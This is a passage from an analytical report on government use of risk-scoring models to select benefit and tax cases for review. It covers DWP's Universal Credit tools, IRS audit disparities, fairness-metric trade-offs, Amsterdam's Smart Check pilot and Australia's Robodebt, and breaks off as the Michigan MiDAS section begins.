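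Judging by the lift, staff would have rejected about 2,400 requests instead of 7,000, and saved about £1.5m instead of £4.4m, if they had reviewed the same number chosen at random. The score therefore added about £2.9m over three years to what random checks would have saved, assuming the lift was constant and fraudulent requests were of similar size in both groups.

DWP has since assessed the model again. Its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* on the effectiveness assessment (2026) is dated 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published it in September. The 2.9 figure covers April 2024 to March 2025, so any newer figure in that assessment should take precedence.

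### Did the model reduce advances fraud?

DWP says the model contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of advances fraud. The comparison starts from an estimate of £98m to £147m for roughly the first 18 months after DWP let people apply for advances online. According to its impact assessment, DWP multiplied the 97,780 suspected cases it had identified by the end of 2019 by an assumed £1,000 or £1,500 each. At the 2024-25 average advance of about £570, the same cases would have come to £56m. Fraudulent requests may well have been larger than average, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed amount.

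Later estimates use a different method and a wider definition of fraud. According to Schofield, DWP put the loss at £20m to £85m in 2021-22 and at £0 to £60m in 2024-25. These ranges overlap too much to establish a fall between those two years. The loss probably did fall sharply after 2019, but if the National Audit Office is right that DWP has used the model since May 2022, most of that fall must have come before the model could have had much effect.

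The model's direct savings are also too small to explain much of the fall in losses. If annual losses fell by only £20m, savings of about £1.5m a year would account for less than a tenth of the fall. Schofield credits the department's overall improvements in controls with preventing far more fraud than the model caught directly. Some of that prevention may be deterrence, since organised fraudsters are likely to stop once their requests keep failing. The model could have contributed to the deterrence, but DWP has no measurement that separates its effect from that of the other controls.

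Schofield also says that DWP can't give precise statistics because it has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances. That is odd, because if the model's control sample represents all scored requests, the share that staff refuse is an estimate of how common fraud is among them. The sample may be too small, or the checks too light, for official statistics. Even so, Parliament would learn more from the refusal rate and its margin of error than from a range that starts at zero.

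### Targeted Case Review

Targeted Case Review, which checks existing Universal Credit claims, works on a much larger scale. It grew from seven staff in February 2022 to around 6,000 by March 2025, including employees of the contractor TP, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Its staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581m, 11% more than DWP had expected.

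The 20% hit rate in 2024-25 was below the 24% DWP had expected. DWP's random sample for the national statistics also found errors in 24% of Universal Credit claims. That is higher than the 21% that were overpaid, presumably because it includes underpaid claims. Taken at face value, these figures give the targeted reviews a lift of 0.83, so DWP would have found more incorrect claims by choosing at random.

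DWP responds that the two exercises have different aims and methods. The random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while Targeted Case Review looks for larger ones. This defence is reasonable because a lower hit rate can go with a higher yield, as it did in the IRS pilot.

The two measures can differ greatly. In the audit simulation by Henderson and colleagues, always picking the returns with the highest predicted adjustments had a lift of only about 1.35, but it found 3.4 times as much money as random selection.

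It is harder to tell whether Targeted Case Review follows the same pattern. Its savings average about £505 per review. In 2024-25, DWP overpaid 9.7% of Universal Credit spending, so a hypothetical household receiving £10,000 a year would have been overpaid by £970 on average. If the programme were good at finding claims with large errors, we might expect it to save more than £970 per review. But this comparison is crude because the statistical reviews behind the 9.7% figure may be more thorough, and they count some people who fail to respond as fraud cases. DWP could settle this by publishing the average error per claim for both types of review, using the same minimum amount.

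In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing whether a machine-learning model could select cases better within Targeted Case Review. Sarah Healey, DWP's new permanent secretary, said that the model helps officials prioritise cases and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Staff still decide what happens to each claim.

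The report gives no results from the trial. A convincing test would randomly assign some reviews to the model, some to DWP's existing selection method and some to chance. Staff would review all three groups the same way, without knowing how each case was selected. DWP could then compare the hit rate and the money found per hour of work. Comparing the model only with a random sample would not show whether the model improves on the existing method.

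A DWP spokesperson told IBTimes UK that Targeted Case Review had saved £1.7bn. The department expects savings of £13.6bn by March 2030, which leaves £11.9bn still to save if it counts both figures the same way. Its original target was £2bn by 2026-27.

Universal Credit payments have become more accurate while the programme has grown. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts overpayments at 8.5% of spending in 2025-26, down from 9.7% a year earlier and the lowest rate since the benefit's full introduction. At 2025-26 spending levels, the difference is worth about £950m a year. Most of it comes from less fraud over earnings, such as self-employed claimants declaring too little income.

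Targeted Case Review may have contributed to the fall in the overpayment rate, but the auditors do not attribute the fall to it or to the advances model. The mix of claimants also changed as DWP moved people from older benefits to Universal Credit. Spending rose from £65.3bn to £79.2bn in the same year, so the amount overpaid still increased, from about £6.4bn to £6.7bn.

### Why savings claims are hard to compare

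Agencies use "savings" to mean several different things. DWP's total for its counter-fraud work combines past overpayments staff have identified with an estimate of future overpayments they have prevented, and neither is the same as money recovered.

Suppose a reviewer finds that a claimant has been overpaid £200 a month for ten months, a total of £2,000. If DWP assumes that the error would have continued for another year, it can add £2,400 and report a saving of £4,400. But if the claimant was going to start a job and leave Universal Credit in three months, the future saving is only £600. DWP may also recover the £2,000 slowly, for example at £50 a month, or never recover all of it. Preventing an overpayment is often better than recovering one because it avoids creating a debt. But the amount prevented depends on how long DWP assumes the overpayments would have continued, and a small change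 in that assumption can alter the total considerably.

Some tools have benefits other than saving money. DWP uses a machine learning model to identify child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so caseworkers can intervene early. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, DWP estimates that the project keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time. The table compares this model with the two Universal Credit programmes and the IRS model that recommends which issues to examine on a return.

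| Tool or programme | Reported benefit | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit advances model | £4.4m since May 2022 | Apparently the value of the advances that staff refused |
| Targeted Case Review | £581m to March 2025 | Past overpayments found, plus an estimate of future ones prevented |
| Child maintenance model | 715 cases a month, and the time of 49 full-time staff | Arrears prevented and staff time saved |
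| IRS issue recommendations | $26.1m a year | Extra tax that 14 reassigned employees could assess, not tax collected |

Ratios between these figures therefore mean little. The advances model accounts for about 0.1% of the £4.5bn that DWP says its counter-fraud work saved from April 2022 to March 2025, but it covers a small type of payment and probably needs far fewer staff than Targeted Case Review.

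Most of these savings claims also lack a control group. Some claimants correct their own mistakes, and other checks would catch some errors a few months later. Counting the full value of every error as a saving therefore overstates a programme's effect, and two programmes may count the same error. Even for the advances model, which has a control group, the reported figure is the total value of rejected requests, not the amount by which the model outperformed random checks.

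The savings totals also leave out the cost of the reviews. If each of the 6,000 people working on Targeted Case Review cost a hypothetical £40,000 a year including overheads, together they would cost £240m a year. The programme could still easily be worthwhile, especially since it had far fewer staff in its first two years, but its net benefit would be well below the headline figure. Costs also matter for fraud controls as a whole. The head of the National Audit Office believes DWP could not get fraud and error below 1% under the current benefits system without much more intensive and costly checks. He now wants evidence that the department's approach is cost-effective.

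None of the savings figures accounts for the burden on claimants. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów*, people under review have 14 days to provide evidence, which may include documents that are several years old, and risk losing their benefit if they fail. If the 20% hit rate applied to all 1.15 million reviews, about 920,000 of the claims were correct. If proving each one took three hours, those claimants spent about 2.8 million hours in total.

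Some of this burden is unavoidable, because officials can't confirm that a claim is correct without checking it. But agencies could reduce it by asking for fewer documents or allowing more time. The Administrative Fairness Lab also wants DWP to review each person no more than once a year. Better selection would help too, because fewer people with correct claims would be checked. For the advances model, the people checked despite having correct claims are disproportionately older claimants and non-UK nationals.

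## Who gets selected, and can the selection be made fair?

Agencies use scoring to check some people more than others. This raises a fairness problem when the people they check most share an age, a nationality or a race, especially if many of their claims are correct. Academics have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and some of them are incompatible, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) explains.

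### Three measures that conflict

An agency can aim to send the same share of each group to an official (equal referral rates). It can aim for officials to find errors equally often among the people they review from each group (equal hit rates). Or it can aim to give people with correct claims the same chance of referral in every group (equal false-positive rates).

Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 claims, and 200 of A's claims and 100 of B's are wrong. In group A, the agency flags 120 of the wrong claims and 80 of the correct ones. The table shows what could happen in group B if the agency sets B's threshold to match A on one measure at a time.

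| | Group A | Group B, same false-positive rate | Group B, same hit rate | Group B, same referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 120 of 200 | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Correct claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 | 30 of 900 | 132 of 900 |
| Referral rate | 20% | 15% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 40% | 60% | 34% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 3.3% | 14.7% |

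With equal false-positive rates, 60% of flags are right in group A but only 40% in group B. With equal hit rates, a person with a correct claim is three times as likely to be reviewed in group A as in group B. With equal referral rates, two thirds of the reviews in group B find no error.

Rearranging the formula for the hit rate shows why the agency can't simply pick a better threshold:

hit rate / (1 − hit rate) = (detection rate / false-positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

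If the detection and false-positive rates are the same in both groups, the group with more errors must have the higher hit rate. To match both hit rates and false-positive rates, the agency would have to catch a larger share of the wrong claims in B than in A. In this example that share would be 135%, which is impossible.

The measures also need different evidence. An agency can compare referral rates without knowing whose claims were wrong. To compare hit rates, it needs officials' findings on the people they reviewed. To compare false-positive rates, it must also know how many unreviewed claims were correct, which it can learn only from random checks.

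### Race and American tax audits

The IRS does not collect data on race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000, and found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018.

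The researchers inferred race from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They started from the share of the population that is Black, about 12%, and adjusted it for how much more common each clue is among Black people than among others. For example, if a first name is three times as common among Black people, a surname twice as common and a neighbourhood four times as common, the odds rise from 12:88 to 288:88, a probability of 77%. The calculation assumes the clues are independent among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true.

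The team then estimated the audit gap in two ways. One method counts the return in the example as 77% of a Black taxpayer's return and 23% of someone else's. It understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability. The other fits a straight line to audit rates against the estimated probability and takes the difference between the line's two ends. It overstates the gap if people with typically Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits whatever their race, perhaps because they tend to be poorer.

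Treasury economists checked which way each method errs by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which list voters' self-reported race. Both methods erred in the expected direction, so the true gap should lie between their estimates of 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Such a gap is large when the IRS audits only 0.54% of all returns. The check is limited because taxpayers in other states may differ from those in North Carolina.

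Much of the gap comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often than most taxpayers, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Among claimants alone, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The gap also remained among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

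The most convincing explanation is the model's prediction target, or label. The IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government can pay out as a refund. But a claimant can also underpay by hiding income. Suppose one person claims $3,000 in credits for a child who lives elsewhere. Another hides business income, which gains him $2,000 in credits and saves him $6,000 in tax. A model that predicts overclaimed credits ranks the first person higher, while one that predicts all unpaid tax ranks the second higher.

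Elzayn and colleagues tested the two targets on nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns. They chose Black EITC claimants for audit more often than other claimants when they selected by overclaimed credits, but less often when they selected by total underreported tax. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black, while Black claimants' returns appeared more likely to break the rules about which children a person can claim.

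The target is probably only part of the cause. The gap in actual audits was larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would imply, and the researchers suspect that data such as custody records predict eligibility better for some groups than for others. Deliberate discrimination by staff is an unlikely explanation, since the IRS selects most EITC audits automatically and without seeing race. If the IRS selected the same number of EITC audits by total unpaid tax, it would find more money and reduce the share of audited taxpayers who are Black, although each audit would cost more because business income is harder to check.

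The IRS responded to this research in a September 2023 letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and some other refundable credits, and change how it selects EITC returns. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall racial gap, but the gap among EITC claimants depends more on how the IRS selects the remaining audits.

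### Predicting errors or dollars

The choice of target also affects how often each income group is audited. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used random audits from 2010 to 2014 and found that people with higher incomes were more likely to understate their tax by over $200, and that the top tenth by income understated it by the largest amounts. But for several years the IRS audited people with incomes of roughly $7,000 to $26,000 more often than any higher-income tenth of the population.

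The researchers expected that a more accurate model might correct this. They trained several models on three quarters of the random audits and tested them on the rest. Each model selected the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, equivalent to about 1.1 million audits a year. One of the models, linear discriminant analysis, represents the method the IRS has used for decades.

| Model and target | Extra tax found per year | Audits with no significant change | Cost to the IRS |
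|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, chance of an error | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest, chance of an error | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest, dollars of error | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |

The random forest that predicted the chance of an error did so very well, but it selected nobody in the top fifth by income and found half as much money as the older method. It ignored the size of the error, so it would rank a near-certain $300 mistake above a 60% chance of a $50,000 one. When Black and colleagues trained the same type of model to predict the dollar amount of the error, audits shifted sharply towards people with high incomes and revenue more than tripled.

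Predicting dollars would lead to audits of more people with accurate returns. About 260,000 of the 1.1 million audits would result in no significant change, compared with about 39,000 under the random forest that predicted errors. However, the people audited despite accurate returns would be richer on average and better able to pay for help. The selection model that the IRS piloted involves a similar trade-off.

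The team also tried standard methods for making a model fairer. Requiring the random forest that predicted errors to catch an equal share of misreporters at every income level cut revenue from $3.05bn to $0.69bn. A simpler rule, that audit rates must never fall as income rises, cut it only to $3.00bn. Neither method came close to the revenue from predicting dollar amounts, so choosing a good prediction target seems better than correcting a model built on a bad one.

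Even the dollar target does not guarantee that audits rise with income. Audits of low-income people are cheap because the IRS does most of them by mail. When Black and colleagues selected the audits with the highest return per dollar spent, nearly all the selected audits were of lower-income people. The IRS's budget therefore affects both how many people it audits and which people it audits.

### Whom DWP's model selects

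DWP's fairness assessment of its Universal Credit advances model compares referral rates and hit rates between groups for 2024-25. DWP gives only the ratios between groups, not the rates themselves, and calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative referral rate | Relative hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
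| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks, because it is for people aged 66 and over, who make up only 0.1% of the cases. They are also an unusual group, because most people that age can't claim Universal Credit. Those who can either qualify through a partner or have moved from tax credits, an older benefit.

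The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying. The model refers them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but of those referred, officials refuse the advance only 0.58 times as often. People in the older group must therefore be at least 2.8 times as likely to be reviewed and then approved. This is hard to defend even on efficiency grounds, because relatively few of the extra reviews end in refusal.

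The measures conflict for non-UK nationals, for example. Their hit rate is nearly the same as that of UK nationals, so by that measure the model treats the two groups equally. But an honest non-UK national is more than twice as likely to be checked as an honest UK national, and most people who request an advance are presumably honest.

DWP judges fairness by whether the two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. It counts the result for couples as a "good" outcome because both their referral rate and their hit rate are lower than those of single claimants. This test is odd, because a relative hit rate of 0.24 means that a flag on a couple's request is about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single claimant's. To equalise hit rates, DWP would probably have to flag far fewer couples.

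All the hit rates also depend on officials' judgement, because DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral. Suppose officials refuse 100 of every 1,000 flagged UK nationals and 97 of every 1,000 flagged non-UK nationals, which gives a relative hit rate of 0.97. If 5 of the refusals of UK nationals and 20 of the refusals of non-UK nationals are mistakes, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to verify, the true relative hit rate is 77/95, or 0.81. Nothing published suggests that officials make such mistakes more often with non-UK nationals, but a relative hit rate of 0.97 doesn't rule it out.

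DWP could not test the model's fairness for most of the characteristics that equality law protects, such as ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about these characteristics, and DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group responds. Too few of the people the model flagged had responded. Fraudsters may be especially unlikely to answer optional questions.

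Age was therefore the only protected characteristic in the analysis. DWP says nationality is not a protected characteristic, though the Equality Act's definition of race includes it. The department found no direct proxies for the other characteristics, but it might be able to adapt the American method of estimating race from names and neighbourhoods. It would need British data on names and would have to check the estimates against people whose ethnicity is known.

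### DWP's defence and its critics

DWP concludes that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it is reasonable to keep using the model. It mainly argues that an official always reviews the evidence before refusing an advance. It also points to the short typical delay and the claimant's right to ask again.

The department also says that a high referral rate doesn't mean a group commits more fraud. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a false request may resemble legitimate requests from a particular group. This is plausible, especially when criminals use invented or stolen identities. But it doesn't help an honest applicant whom DWP checks because a criminal pretended to be someone like her.

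DWP accepts that the model works less well than it should for some age groups and for non-UK nationals, and has promised to retrain it. Critics object that it should have fixed the model before using it, and Selman of the Public Law Project called its approach "hurt first, fix later". According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, an internal assessment in February 2024 had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but DWP decided that they raised no immediate concerns and continued to use the model.

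The critics also object to the secrecy. Public Law Project complains that DWP has refused to explain how it would decide whether a system is discriminatory. DWP could publish that test without telling fraudsters which features the model uses. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch calls on the department to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. The model's direct savings have been small, which makes a pause easier to justify, though DWP could reply that without the model it would have to choose between more fraud and more checks on everyone.

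The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), the official body that protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, examined DWP's model and decided to take no further action. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says DWP showed it, partly through classified information, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA also concludes that EU citizens with protected rights face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model.

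The IMA has seen evidence that the public has not, but its published reasoning is weak. Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't prevent unequal selection, just as the IRS audited racial groups at different rates without knowing taxpayers' race. DWP's figures show that the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. EU citizens may fare better than other foreign nationals, but DWP has published only a single figure for all non-UK nationals.

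### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to make its selection fair. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications for social assistance its investigators should examine. Caseworkers chose them at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems more often and avoid another disaster like the national childcare benefits scandal. It projected that the model would save €2.4m a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

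The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact adds to a score. The final version used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

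The tool could flag an application for assistance but could not refuse it. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool, one employee would check whether a flagged application should be investigated, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The design was therefore detection-only, with more human involvement than DWP describes for advances.

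The city consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which called in March 2022 for the project to stop. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate. The developers continued with the project but, according to its page on openresearch.amsterdam, used the council's advice to remove potentially discriminatory variables, including year of birth.

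Amsterdam measured fairness by the false-positive share, the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted needless investigations to burden each group equally. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses data from the city to compare the first model's results on this and other measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
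|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Hit rate | 60.4% | 66.7% | Dutch |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False-positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |

The figures imply that the city's staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch cases worth investigating. The base rates therefore differed, and the measures conflicted as in the example with groups A and B. But the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff were more suspicious of non-Dutch applicants in the past, that suspicion would have inflated that group's base rate and made the model's flags on the group look more accurate.

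The city also ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its caseworkers' errors in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

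To correct the model, the developers changed how much each old case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants' cases that had been worth investigating and more weight to their other cases, and did the opposite for Western applicants. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases were worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17, both groups contribute 52.5 cases worth investigating. Once the other cases are adjusted to match, the model no longer learns from this file that non-Western applicants are riskier.

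The correction nearly equalised the groups' false-positive shares, but the gap between hit rates grew, and so did the gap in false-positive rates between parents and other applicants. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy every fairness measure, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it argues that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another.

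The city was now optimistic. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 the city started using it on real applications. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications over a few months, though sources give different dates.

Lighthouse Reports reported that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. It also reported that the bias had returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

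The excess investigations probably happened because the training cases made the scores too high for ordinary applicants. More than half of those cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold to reduce the number of investigations.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 8% of all applicants. A 22% gap would then mean it wrongly flagged about 70 women and 58 men, a difference that could easily be chance. If the model wrongly flagged many more people, chance would be a less likely explanation.

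The project page gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so its account is easier to check, although it admits that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. In both accounts, Amsterdam could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

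Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. It then went back to selection by caseworkers, whose choices it had analyzed and found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

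Amsterdam was probably right not to put more applicants through a model that had not proved better than its staff. But this doesn't show that human selection is fairer, because the city repeatedly postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases. The pilot also shows that a model can pass a fairness test on old cases and fail on new ones. Hilde Weerts, a researcher in algorithmic fairness, similarly says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. That is a good reason to test a model first without letting its flags affect anyone, and to keep measuring its fairness once they do.

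Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. When an agency reports no evidence of bias, it may not have tested for any. Journalists who obtained Rotterdam's model found that it scored recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

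### Does human review make unequal selection harmless?

Human review can't correct unequal selection, because the official sees only the people the agency has selected. Agencies often defend unequal selection by pointing out that an official examines each case before anyone loses money, and a careful official can indeed stop a mistaken flag from becoming a wrongful refusal.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 claimants, and 100 claims in each are wrong. The agency reviews 400 claims in the first neighbourhood and 100 in the second, choosing at random within each, and its officials never make a mistake. On average, this is what happens:

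| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 400 | 100 |
| People with correct claims who go through a review | 360 | 90 |
| Errors found | 40 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 90 |

Every determination is right, but four times as many people in the first neighbourhood have to repay money for the same kinds of error. The agency's records will also contain four times as many errors from that neighbourhood, so the selective labels problem could make its next model overestimate the risk there.

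A review can also cost people money even when their claims are correct. About two thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, which a family may need for rent or car repairs. Nearly all of these audits are by mail, and the IRS generally disallows a credit if the taxpayer doesn't reply by the deadline. If the agency in the example did the same, and one in ten people with correct claims failed to send documents in time, 36 people in the first neighbourhood and 9 in the second would lose money they were entitled to, even though the officials had followed the rules in every case.

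Being selected can also do harm that is harder to measure. Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes unannounced. One man told Big Brother Watch that the demands for evidence in a Targeted Case Review had put him under serious "psychological strain". Elzayn and colleagues cite research suggesting that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. An agency might mistake the resulting fall in claims for a success.

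Agencies can still have good reason to review some groups more often than others. If the first neighbourhood really had four times as many errors, it would be reasonable to review more claims there. Equal referral rates would waste staff time and disturb more people with correct claims in the second neighbourhood. But people with correct claims in the first neighbourhood would still carry most of the burden. The agency therefore has a stronger duty to keep reviews short and easy to complete when it selects some groups much more often than others.

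The seriousness of unequal selection depends on what a review does to people. A referral rate 2.27 times as high is a fairly minor problem if a check delays an advance by a day, but a serious one if it freezes a tax refund for months. DWP's median of one day doesn't show whether older people or foreign nationals wait longer than others, and it leaves out everyone whose advance an official refused by mistake.

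## What happened when systems acted on their own findings?

A mistaken flag does the most harm when an agency acts on it before anyone checks it. In Australia and Michigan, computers issued debts and fraud findings that no official had reviewed. In the United Kingdom, officials stopped families' Child Benefit because of a data match and looked into most of the cases afterwards.

### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over every fortnight

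Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The department compared the earnings people had reported to it with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight because each fortnight's benefit depended on them. But the department used the tax figure as an annual total, which doesn't show when somebody earned the money.

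The department filled this gap with income averaging. It divided the year's earnings by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then claims benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$13,000 | A$0 | A$13,000 |
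| Averaged earnings | A$6,500 | A$6,500 | A$13,000 |

Averaging assigns A$500 of income to every fortnight, so the person seems to have earned A$6,500 over the 13 fortnights of the claim. They truthfully reported earning nothing, but now appear to have hidden a job. If a hypothetical benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$500 reduces each payment by A$200. The department would therefore demand A$2,600 from someone it had paid correctly.

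More generally:

invented income = year's earnings × (fortnights on benefit / 26) − actual earnings while on benefit

The result is zero for someone with the same part-time wage all year, so averaging does them no harm. It is large for people who earned a good wage before or after a spell on benefit. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. An Australian who finishes a degree in November and starts a full-time job in January does both in the same tax year, so averaging treats part of the salary as if it were earned during the months of study.

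An older system for matching benefit and tax records had found around 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest. From July 2016, the department automated most of the work that followed a match. The software asked recipients to confirm or correct their income, used their average income if they did not, and calculated the debt. The government expected it to produce up to 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases staff had investigated in a year.

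Recipients could respond, but they had to prove that they did not owe the money. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department pursued supposed overpayments going back to the 2010-11 financial year, so people needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. Some debts were older than the period for which the tax office tells Australians to keep records. The notices also did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, which made it hard to know what to dispute.

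Complaints began soon after the automated notices went out. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and in April 2017 recommended clearer letters and more help with evidence, but the scheme continued. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual cases. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else. The government did not concede until November 2019, in the Federal Court, that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaged income alone. Government lawyers had advised before the scheme began that it did not comply with the law, but this emerged only later.

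By then the department had raised A$1.73bn in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had wrongfully recovered over A$750m from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In its 2023 report, it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

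The government settled a class action in 2021, dropping the invalid debts and agreeing to pay A$112m. That sum covered legal costs and interest for some of the victims, according to Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The victims' lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024, after new findings of misconduct by public servants, and the government agreed to pay another A$475m. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment will be about A$3,800.

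The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives a larger total of A$548.5m, which adds legal and administration costs to the A$475m. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4bn, but most of that seems to be refunds and cancelled debts, money the government had no right to. Even before the refunds, Robodebt did not make much money. In September 2019 the government said it had spent A$606m on the scheme and recouped A$785m, a gain of A$179m.

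### MiDAS: from a mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system cost $52m and removed human review from the claims process, according to Bridge Michigan. Among other tasks, it searched for claimants whose records suggested fraud.

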